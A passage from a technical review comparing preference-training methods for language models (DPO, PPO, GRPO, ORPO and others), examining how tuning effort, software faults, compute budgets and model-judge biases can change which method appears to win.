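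Anyone who reads that PPO lost to DPO on a hard task therefore needs to know which version of PPO was used. The version of DPO matters too, and Xu and colleagues put less work into DPO than PPO on the code tasks. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and, on a smaller model, three values of $\beta$ and two reference models, but they report no series of improvements like the one for PPO. They trained DPO for one pass through the code data because its performance got worse with more training, while they trained PPO for 16 passes.

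The DPO results on code seem to reflect failed training as much as a weakness of the method. Iterative DPO scored below SFT at all three model sizes. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, ordinary DPO solved nothing and wrote many meaningless snippets, although the SFT model had solved 15.2 percent. PPO also did slightly worse than SFT on the introductory problems with the 7B model, solving 29.4 percent compared with 30.0 percent.

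Tuning made much less difference in dialogue. A separate reward model scored basic PPO at 0.706 and tuned PPO at 0.718, both well above DPO's 0.611. Poor tuning would not have reversed this result, so it can't fully explain the conflict with Rafailov and colleagues. But PPO's lead was less clear when GPT-4 compared the answers directly. On 100 prompts, PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30, with 28 ties, and a gap that size could easily be chance. Human evaluators also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29 percent.

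### The data DPO starts from

In their safety experiments, Xu and colleagues looked at how well DPO's starting model fitted its preference pairs. The pairs came from SafeRLHF, which labels each pair separately for helpfulness and safety. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In a second version, they trained this model further with SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference model.

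The table shows the share of answers that an evaluation model rated safe, and a helpfulness score measured against an existing model called Beaver.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
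| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Using the better-matched model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller gap between the model's own answers and those in the dataset. This is plausible, but the extra SFT also taught the model to give safe answers, which would have helped even if the match made no difference. PPO's safety rate hardly changed, because it was already near 100 percent.

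Rafailov and colleagues avoided such mismatches. Their summary pairs came from a model similar to the one they trained. For dialogue, where no suitable SFT model existed, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. They therefore never ran the version of DPO that Xu and colleagues found weakest on SafeRLHF.

The table also does not fully support the claim that PPO won every test. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains on pairs of new answers written by the current model and labeled by a reward model, produced slightly more safe answers than PPO, but they were much less helpful. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues' final comparison used the version with 95.8 percent safe answers. An earlier version was less safe but more helpful than PPO started from the Alpaca model, so some of DPO's low helpfulness came from their choice of which pairs to discard. PPO after SFT on safe answers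 still beat every version of ordinary DPO on both safety and helpfulness.

### Equal labels, different datasets

Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through SFT, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. They averaged the results over six categories covering 11 benchmarks.

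PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. The choice of dataset mattered far more. In a wider test of 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena data from 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled pairs. A study that trained PPO on a weak dataset and DPO on a good one could easily find DPO far ahead.

That range somewhat exaggerates the importance of data, since it is the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets, while the difference between the two algorithms is an average. About 60 percent of the range comes from safety scores, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after training on the Arena data. But even without the safety category, the two datasets differ by 4.6 points.

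The overall average hides large differences between categories:

| Category | PPO's average lead | Smallest and largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
| Coding | 2.9 | 0.5 to 6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to 2.2 |
| Safety | 2.3 | −0.7 to 12.1 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 | −1.1 to 1.6 |

PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness, so a study that tested only truthfulness would have concluded that DPO was better. PPO's advantage in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, an older set of Arena data on which DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety on average. Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset. These results are hard to compare with those of Rafailov and colleagues, who reported a win rate on summaries, which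 does not measure any of these skills separately.

The training data also differed despite the equal labels, because PPO learned from its own new answers as well. The comparison is a fair test of what each method can do with a fixed supply of labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule.

Ivison and colleagues also gave PPO prompts without labelled answers, like the extra posts in Rafailov and colleagues' summary experiment. Whether these prompts helped depended on the reward model. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 46 to 62 percent. With a 13B reward model trained on the same preference data, PPO did worse using mathematics prompts than using the prompts the reward model had been trained on. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the overall average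 with every reward model they tried. So the extra prompts may have helped PPO in the summary experiment, but we can't assume they did.

### A large sweep and a different DPO

Spangher and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 3,500 training runs on 2B-parameter Gemma models. They tested the algorithms on summarization with a learned reward model, summarization with a rule-based reward, and helpful and harmless dialogue. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. They then used a 7B Gemma model to compare the best versions' outputs with those of the SFT model.

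| Algorithm | Summaries: win rate over SFT | Dialogue: win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

GRPO is a variant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of a group of answers. GRPO and REINFORCE both matched DPO or came close to it, and GRPO did better than DPO on summaries, so the table is not evidence that DPO beats reinforcement learning in general. PPO's weak result is specific to that method, or to the way Spangher and colleagues ran it.

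Spangher and colleagues also used a different form of DPO, which gathers new preferences during training and so learns from the model's current answers, as PPO does. Rafailov and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues in their main dialogue test all used stored preference pairs. Spangher and colleagues' result therefore neither confirms that ordinary DPO is better than PPO nor contradicts Ivison and colleagues' finding that it is slightly worse.

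The sweep may also not have included low enough learning rates. Many of the best runs, for DPO on all three tasks and for PPO on two, used $10^{-7}$, the lowest value tried. An even lower rate might have worked better, and the improvement could differ between algorithms. Xu and colleagues trained PPO at $10^{-5}$, a hundred times higher, though their models, batches and software were different too.

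For PPO, the third setting in the sweep was the sampling temperature. The sweep did not cover batch size or normalized advantages, which strongly affected Xu and colleagues' results on code. Even a large number of runs can miss the settings that matter. The test set had only 200 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of almost 7 points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70 percent. DPO's lead of 10 or 11 points is probably real for these models, but the order of the top few algorithms is uncertain.

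### Stored answers and fresh answers

Most of these studies changed the algorithm and the source of the answers together. Other researchers have tried to separate them.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish training methods by whether they use on-policy sampling, which means training on answers the current model generates, and whether they have what the paper calls a negative gradient, which means training actively makes some answers less likely. PPO has both features, DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred answers has neither. They found that each feature generally helps and that the benefits can add up. If so, PPO's main advantage over DPO should come from on-policy sampling.

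They also tested when fresh answers matter. In one experiment, PPO trained a model to write very short answers, which the reference model rarely produced. The researchers varied how many answers the model generated before training on them, but kept each update at 64 answers. The model learned faster when it generated fewer at a time, which kept the answers fresher. In another experiment, the reward favoured answers of about average length, which the reference model already produced often, and freshness made little difference.

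One possible reason the DPO and PPO studies disagree is that their reference models differed in how likely they were to produce good answers. The fresh answers PPO samples during training should help most when good answers are unlikely under the reference model, so PPO's lead should be larger in those cases. Rafailov and colleagues' summary model had already learned from human-written summaries, while Xu and colleagues' Alpaca model gave safe answers only 41.6 percent of the time. The explanation fits both cases, but it is a guess because neither paper measured how likely the best answers were.

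Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, instead used the same loss in all their main runs. This was IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The offline runs learned from stored preference pairs, while the online runs learned from answers the model generated during training, labeled by a preference model trained on those same stored pairs. The online runs therefore had fresh answers but no extra labels from outside.

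Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets at a given KL distance from the reference model, and its peak performance was higher. The gap was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training but used fixed settings for online training, so any advantage from tuning went mostly to offline training, although the fixed settings came from earlier tuning on the summary task.

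Online training might do better because it uses a larger variety of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run. In random order, they gave little improvement over the original dataset, except on data from Chatbot Arena, where offline training came close to online training. Pairs written by a fully trained online model did not close the gap either, but shuffling the online pairs only slightly did no harm. The answers seem to have to be close to what the model would write at that point in training, though not completely up to date.

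The models in this study were small (770 million parameters in most runs), and an 11B model provided all the labels and the final judgments. The experiment is strong evidence about sampling under those conditions, but it can't show how people would have judged the answers.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a similar test with a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the DPO loss itself. They varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers to match the model being trained. In offline DPO, they used only answers the model had written before training began. In online DPO, the model wrote new answers after every update. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model with GRPO.

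| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points in mathematics, about 30 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Swapping online DPO for GRPO made a much smaller difference. DPO was ahead on AlpacaEval 2, GRPO was ahead on Arena-Hard, and they were effectively tied in mathematics. Refreshing the answers every 10 updates produced most of the gain on the first two tests, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old answers work well.

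The chat results deserve some caution. The reward model favoured longer answers, and the answers grew longer during online training. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but other preferences that the reward model shares with the GPT-4 judges could still inflate the gains. In some runs, the reference model was updated along with the model that wrote the answers, so the freshness of the answers may not have been the only difference. Spangher and colleagues also found a 17-point gap between GRPO and PPO on summaries, so a tie between online DPO and GRPO doesn't guarantee that online DPO would tie with PPO.

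Xu and colleagues' code results are the main evidence that fresh answers are not enough for DPO. Their iterative DPO learned partly from the model's own programs, labelled almost perfectly by test cases, and still did worse than SFT. This may be because of how they built the pairs. When none of the model's five programs worked, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, which may have looked very different from anything the model would write. Lanchantin and colleagues used only problems for which the model had produced both a right and a wrong answer. No one has tested whether the same rule would fix iterative DPO on APPS.

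Fresh answers also help only if the model can produce some good ones. In Li's mathematics tests, online reinforcement learning performed best at 1.5B parameters but not at 0.5B, where it cost 46 times as much as the offline methods. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own successes. Tajwar and colleagues' advice that on-policy sampling is most useful when good answers are rare therefore doesn't apply when the model can't produce any.

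DPO trained on stored pairs often does worse than methods that learn from fresh answers, but the evidence doesn't show that either DPO or PPO is better overall. When DPO also gets fresh answers, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less, at least on chat and mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues' result remains an exception, since their DPO used stored pairs and still beat PPO. Their PPO may have been undertuned, or the pairs may have suited their model unusually well, but we can't tell which from the published experiments.

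| Study and task | Starting model | Answers used for DPO or IPO | Comparison method | Judge or test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | GPT-J after SFT | Stored | PPO | GPT-4 and people | DPO ahead, 61% to 57% with GPT-4 |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Llama 2 7B | Stored | Tuned PPO | GPT-4 on 100 prompts | PPO ahead, 42 wins to 30 |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Llama 2 7B | New in each round | Tuned PPO | Evaluation models | DPO slightly safer, PPO much more helpful |
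| Xu and colleagues, introductory code | Code Llama 34B | The model's own, plus dataset solutions | Tuned PPO | Test cases | PPO ahead, 44.4% to 34.2% |
| Ivison and colleagues, general skills | Tülu 2 13B | Stored | PPO | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | Gemma 2B after SFT | Fresh | PPO | Gemma 7B on 200 prompts | DPO ahead, 69% to 58% |
| Tang and colleagues, four datasets | T5 with 770M parameters | Stored | IPO with fresh answers | 11B preference model | Fresh answers ahead |
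| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Stored or fresh | GRPO | Math500 | Fresh DPO 58.7, GRPO 58.1, stored DPO 53.7 |

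## Tuning effort, software faults and compute budgets

On Xu and colleagues' code tasks, DPO beat a basic version of PPO but lost to a tuned one. The winner of a comparison can therefore depend on how much tuning researchers do for each method, and they usually do the most for their own.

A comparison can favor the new method without any dishonesty. Someone who develops a new method runs it dozens of times, adjusting the settings when training behaves oddly, until it works. The older method then gets its default settings, or a score copied from an earlier paper. The extra runs find better settings for the new method and also give it more chances of a lucky result. Luck alone can produce a publishable lead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point whatever the settings. The best of 20 runs will then be about 1.9 points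 above the average, so a team that reports its own best run out of 20 and a single run of the older method can expect to lead by that much. Repeating the chosen run with new seeds would remove the effect of luck, but not the benefit of better settings.

The same thing happens in pretraining, where researchers compare optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 of them and reports that fair tuning removed most of the speedups claimed over AdamW, the standard choice. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, also warns that a new method may look worse than it is when run with AdamW's settings.

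### Three rules for fair tuning

The simplest rule is to give every method the same settings, as Li did by using one $\beta$ for both DPO and SimPO, but the best settings can differ widely between methods. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference losses on Llama 3.1 8B. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.0003 for two losses to 1.0 for SimPO, so any single value would have been far off for some of them.

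Another rule is to give every method the same number of trials. This is better, but the trials also have to cover the right range. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. Three of the eight losses did best at the lowest learning rate tested and two at the highest, so better settings may have lain outside the grid, as in Spangher and colleagues' sweep. Methods also differ in how many trials they need. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared several loss functions for reinforcement learning on mathematics. CISPO did about equally well with three values of its main setting, but for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the corresponding setting changed the level of performance that training eventually reached. A small number of trials therefore favours a method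 like CISPO over DAPO, and more trials could narrow the gap.

Researchers can also use the best known settings for each method. Developers choosing a method would often prefer this, since they want to know how good each one can be. But the best known settings usually come from another model or task. SimPO's best $\beta$ was 1.0 for chat on Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for mathematics on Qwen 2.5 7B, while ORPO's was 0.5 for chat and 0.001 for mathematics on the same models. Khatri and colleagues found that the published clipping range for another loss, GSPO, worked poorly on their model until they made it roughly ten times larger. Using the best known settings also favours methods that many groups have already tuned.

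I don't expect the three rules to give the same result, because they test different things. Shared settings show the effect of changing only the loss. Equal trials show what a team with limited resources can expect, and the best settings show what a method can do once someone has tuned it thoroughly.

### ORPO after two changes

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that some published gaps came from the training procedure around a loss and not from the loss itself. They tested this on ORPO and ASFT, which combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. ORPO's original loss is

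$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l), \qquad o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is an answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean), $o$ is the log of its odds, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved it into a separate SFT stage and then trained on the preference term alone. Their second change was to multiply the log odds by an adjustable $\beta$, which the original loss in effect fixes at 1.

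The table shows the first change without the second. All the runs used Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback data.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO, original single stage | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's full loss | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
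| ASFT, original single stage | 14.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT's preference term | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

A comparison of DPO with the original ORPO would have put DPO ahead by 8.6 points on the length-controlled score. When both methods used the same two stages, ORPO led by 0.7 points, which is within the noise, although DPO still led by 2.2 points on each of the other two measures. The extra SFT stage can't explain ORPO's improvement by itself, since adding it did not help when ORPO kept its full loss. Extra tuning can't explain it either, because the two-stage version had only three learning rates to choose from, while the single-stage version had 24 combinations of settings.

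Gorbatovski and colleagues tested $\beta$ in a different setup, with SFT on another dataset, UltraChat, so the gains from tuning it can't simply be added to the scores in the table. Tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled score by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. They chose the best value using the same benchmark on which they reported results, so luck probably accounts for a small part of each gain.

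The two-stage version is the better test of the preference term itself. In a comparison of whole training recipes, though, it arguably no longer counts as ORPO, whose main attraction is that it needs only one stage.

After full tuning, ORPO had the highest length-controlled score of the eight losses, at 28.3 percent, and DPO was fourth at 26.8. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss's three best configurations, ORPO fell to fourth, behind IPO, SimPO and DPO. The order of these four losses therefore depends on whether one counts only each loss's best run, which may have scored highest because of luck or better tuning.

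### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A clearer difference appeared between two groups of losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise: they depend only on the difference between the preferred answer's score and the rejected answer's. ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero are pointwise, which means that they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. With scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, typical examples are

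$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Suppose a good answer scores 3 and a bad one scores 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards the model for shifting all the scores for a prompt, even when this doesn't widen the gap between good and bad answers.

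The table gives the average lead of the four pairwise losses over the four pointwise ones, after tuning. MT-Bench is a chat benchmark scored out of 10 by a model judge. The other measures are win rates, with leads given in percentage points.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 (p = 0.057) | 5.13 (p = 0.014) |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 1.51 (p = 0.014) | 7.36 (p = 0.014) |
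| Arena-Hard | 1.40 (p = 0.014) | 4.85 (p = 0.014) |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 (p = 0.443) | 0.25 (p = 0.014) |

There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value in this test is 1/70, or 0.014. At 8B, the pairwise group's advantage reached that minimum on every measure. At 3B, it reached the minimum on two of the four measures, with much smaller gaps. The 8B pattern also held on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all three win rates. In mathematics, the groups were close on Qwen 2.5 7B but separated at 14B.

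Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that shifting the scores uses up part of what a model can learn. On a task that is very hard for the model, it learns little with either kind of loss. On an easy task, it can shift the scores and still learn the ranking. The difference between the losses should therefore be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their 3B results on Reddit summaries fit this, since seven of the eight losses had win rates above 90 percent and ASFT had 87 percent. They also reproduced the pattern with tiny networks trained on artificial data, where the gap appeared at three hidden units and disappeared in larger networks.

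This is a reasonable explanation, but results from networks of that size are weak evidence about a model with 8 billion parameters. The 3B models won only 10 to 11 percent of their length-controlled comparisons, which also left little room for large gaps. A difference in the number of tuning trials is a less likely explanation, because at 8B the pointwise losses were each tuned over 24 to 36 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, and the pairwise losses over 7 to 24. However, the three losses that did best at the lowest learning rate tested were all pointwise, so an even lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

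### Faults in training software

Careful tuning doesn't help if the software fails to carry out the training as intended. Several papers introduced "mixed-policy" methods, which train on expert solutions and the model's own attempts together, and reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two software faults behind those results.

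The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too big for a processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. DeepSpeed can also save memory by keeping the optimizer on the computer's main processor. In that configuration, it used only the gradients from the first micro-batch and silently dropped the rest. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the training examples would have had no effect on the model. The fault entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, and other training packages that rely on it, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, inherited it.

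The other fault was that OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, although some mini-batches contain many more answer tokens than others. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty method gives 1.5 because each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as each token in the large one.

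Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also ran SFT in verl, a separate package that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests and one general test. The last three rows are calculated from the scores on the individual tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT with both faults | 48.3 |
| SFT, averaging fixed | 49.1 |
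| SFT, DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| SFT, both fixed | 54.0 |
| SFT in verl | 53.8 |
| LUFFY, a mixed-policy method, as published | 52.7 |
| SRFT, a mixed-policy method, as published | 55.9 |
| SFT in verl, then reinforcement learning | 58.9 |

LUFFY is 4.4 points better than the faulty SFT model and 1.3 points worse than the corrected one. The fault created a false advantage because it affected only the SFT baselines, which ran in packages that used DeepSpeed, while the mixed-policy methods ran in verl. A second, independent implementation exposed the fault. More seeds would not have done so, since every run had the same fault, and Limozin and colleagues' three faulty runs varied by less than a point.

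SRFT's SFT baseline was weak because it was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with those settings, it scored 48.3, the same as when they ran it with the software faults. Better settings raised the score to 53.8 and cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The corrected sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning beat SRFT, which had the best published mixed-policy score, by 3.8 points on a set of six mathematics tests. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored higher, by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also reran LUFFY with its original settings and got 46.3 on the mathematics tests, against a published 50.1, so their version of LUFFY may have been weaker than it should be. This doesn't affect the 3.8-point lead, which was measured against SRFT's published score. On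 Llama 3.1 8B, the lead over published results was 22.2 points, but those results used a simpler prompt format, which may account for some of the gap.

These experiments were on mathematics, but the faults were in general SFT code, so any comparison since September 2024 that used the affected configuration for SFT could have the same problem. This includes comparisons of preference methods that start from the SFT model.

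Numerical precision can change a ranking even when the code is correct. In large reinforcement learning systems, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer more precisely raised the projected final pass rate from 52 to 61 percent. In the same basic setup, CISPO was far better than DAPO. In their finished recipe, which included the more precise calculation and several other changes, switching back to DAPO made little difference to the final pass rate. CISPO's advantage in the first test may have come partly from being less sensitive to rounding errors.

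### What an equal budget means

Even well-tuned methods in sound software need a common budget, and there are several to choose from.

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preference choices or example answers | An example may cost more than a choice, and PPO can also learn from answers nobody labelled |
| Prompts | Different questions or tasks used in training | The number of answers the model writes to each one |
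| Generated tokens | Text the model produces during training | The cost of learning from that text; ordinary DPO produces none |
| Processor hours | Number of chips multiplied by running time | The speed of the chips and the efficiency of the software |
| Human hours | Time spent on labelling, writing and tuning | The skill of the people |
| KL | Distance from the reference model | Everything spent on getting there |

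Methods trained on the same amount of data can use very different amounts of compute. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), PPO and several offline methods each trained on 100,000 samples, but PPO took 730 hours on an A100 chip and the offline methods took 65. In PPO's 730 hours, a team could have run an offline method 11 times and kept the best result. The study's PPO software was not fully optimized, so a faster implementation would have narrowed the gap in hours without changing the algorithm.

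Training steps are also an unreliable measure of compute. Limozin and colleagues gave every method 500 steps, but their own sequence also had an SFT stage, so they tested a version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning and a higher learning rate. That version used about $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY, and still scored 55.6 on the mathematics tests, above every published mixed-policy result.

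Labels and human hours can be compared by their cost in dollars, but the result depends on prices. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid about \$0.0023 for each example answer from GPT-4o and \$0.0011 for each preference label. At those prices, 10,000 example answers cost \$23, while 2,500 example answers and 7,500 preference labels cost \$14. The two sets are the same size, but the first costs 64 percent more. For human work, they cite estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for an example and \$0.67 for a preference label. The first set would then cost \$5,000 to \$10,000 and the second about \$6,300 to \$7,500, so either could cost more.

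Although KL isn't a resource that training uses up, researchers hold it equal because a model that has moved further from its reference has had more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against KL at 8B, the pairwise losses reached higher scores than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Such a plot needs a common reference model. The single-stage version of ORPO has none, and KL values measured from different SFT models can't be compared. A strict KL limit can also penalize a method for making large changes that people would want.

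Compute budgets used to matter less than they do now. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, SFT of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) PPO therefore used 12 times as much compute as SFT, but less than 2 percent of the amount used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning now uses much more compute. Khatri and colleagues report that it took 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025, or 3.75 percent of that model's pretraining compute, and that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

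### When the winner changes with the budget

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of labels between SFT and DPO. With fewer than about 1,000 labels, SFT alone did best. With more, combining the two was better, often with most of the labels going to DPO. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 labels with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. But giving DPO all the labels worked badly, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often answered without showing any steps. Studies with 500 and 10,000 labels could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether preference training is worthwhile.

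The amount of SFT data can also reverse a ranking of preference losses. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO beat ASFT by more than seven points after SFT on all of UltraChat, but ASFT was ahead after SFT on 3 percent of it, about 6,200 examples. However, they had tuned both losses on the full dataset, so the settings may have suited ORPO less well on the smaller one.

For processor hours, Khatri and colleagues provide enough detail to work out where a lead changes hands. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and found that the pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

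$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For an 8B model trained on batches of 768 answers, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$. With the larger batch size of 2,048, they were 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. If the starting pass rate is 30 percent, which is an assumption, the curves give these results:

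| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

The smaller batch is far ahead at 8,000 GPU-hours but behind at 50,000. The curves cross at about 38,000 hours, although a different starting rate could move that point by 10,000 hours or more. Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs suggest an error of about two points in the ceiling, so the larger batch's lead is uncertain at 50,000 hours and more convincing at 100,000. Allowing longer answers, of up to 32,000 tokens, similarly slowed the model's early progress and raised its ceiling to 64.5 percent.

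Khatri and colleagues report that whole training recipes can change rank, just as settings such as batch size and answer length can. A recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which would not have shown up in a shorter study. Their own recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling of the five they compared. But it had also received much more tuning for this test, because they had built it by testing one option after another on the same model and data, while the other recipes mostly kept their published designs.

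## Judges, test choice and sample size

After training, researchers must decide which model gives better answers. For open-ended requests, they now mostly use another language model as the judge, because human ratings are slow and expensive. The choice of judge, test and number of prompts can each change which model wins, even when the models stay the same.

### How a model judge compares answers

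Many of the studies above used AlpacaEval 2, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 prompts. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Researchers compare two alignment methods by their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge never compares the two methods' answers directly.

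The two answers are shown in random order because judges often favour an answer for its position. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge saw every pair in both orders and picked the same answer about 80 percent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges and reports that, for most of them, swapping the order changed the verdict more often on a harder benchmark. Random order keeps position bias from favouring one model on average, but the unstable verdicts still add noise, probably most when the two answers are close in quality.

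Other tests, such as MT-Bench, have the judge score each answer instead of choosing between answers. This removes the problem of order, but according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), judges that seem stable when they label answers safe or unsafe become much less reliable when they give graded scores.

Length has a larger effect. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared both sets of answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent, and the detailed answers 64.3 percent. More detail can make an answer better, but a method that only taught a model to write more would also score higher on this test.

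Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

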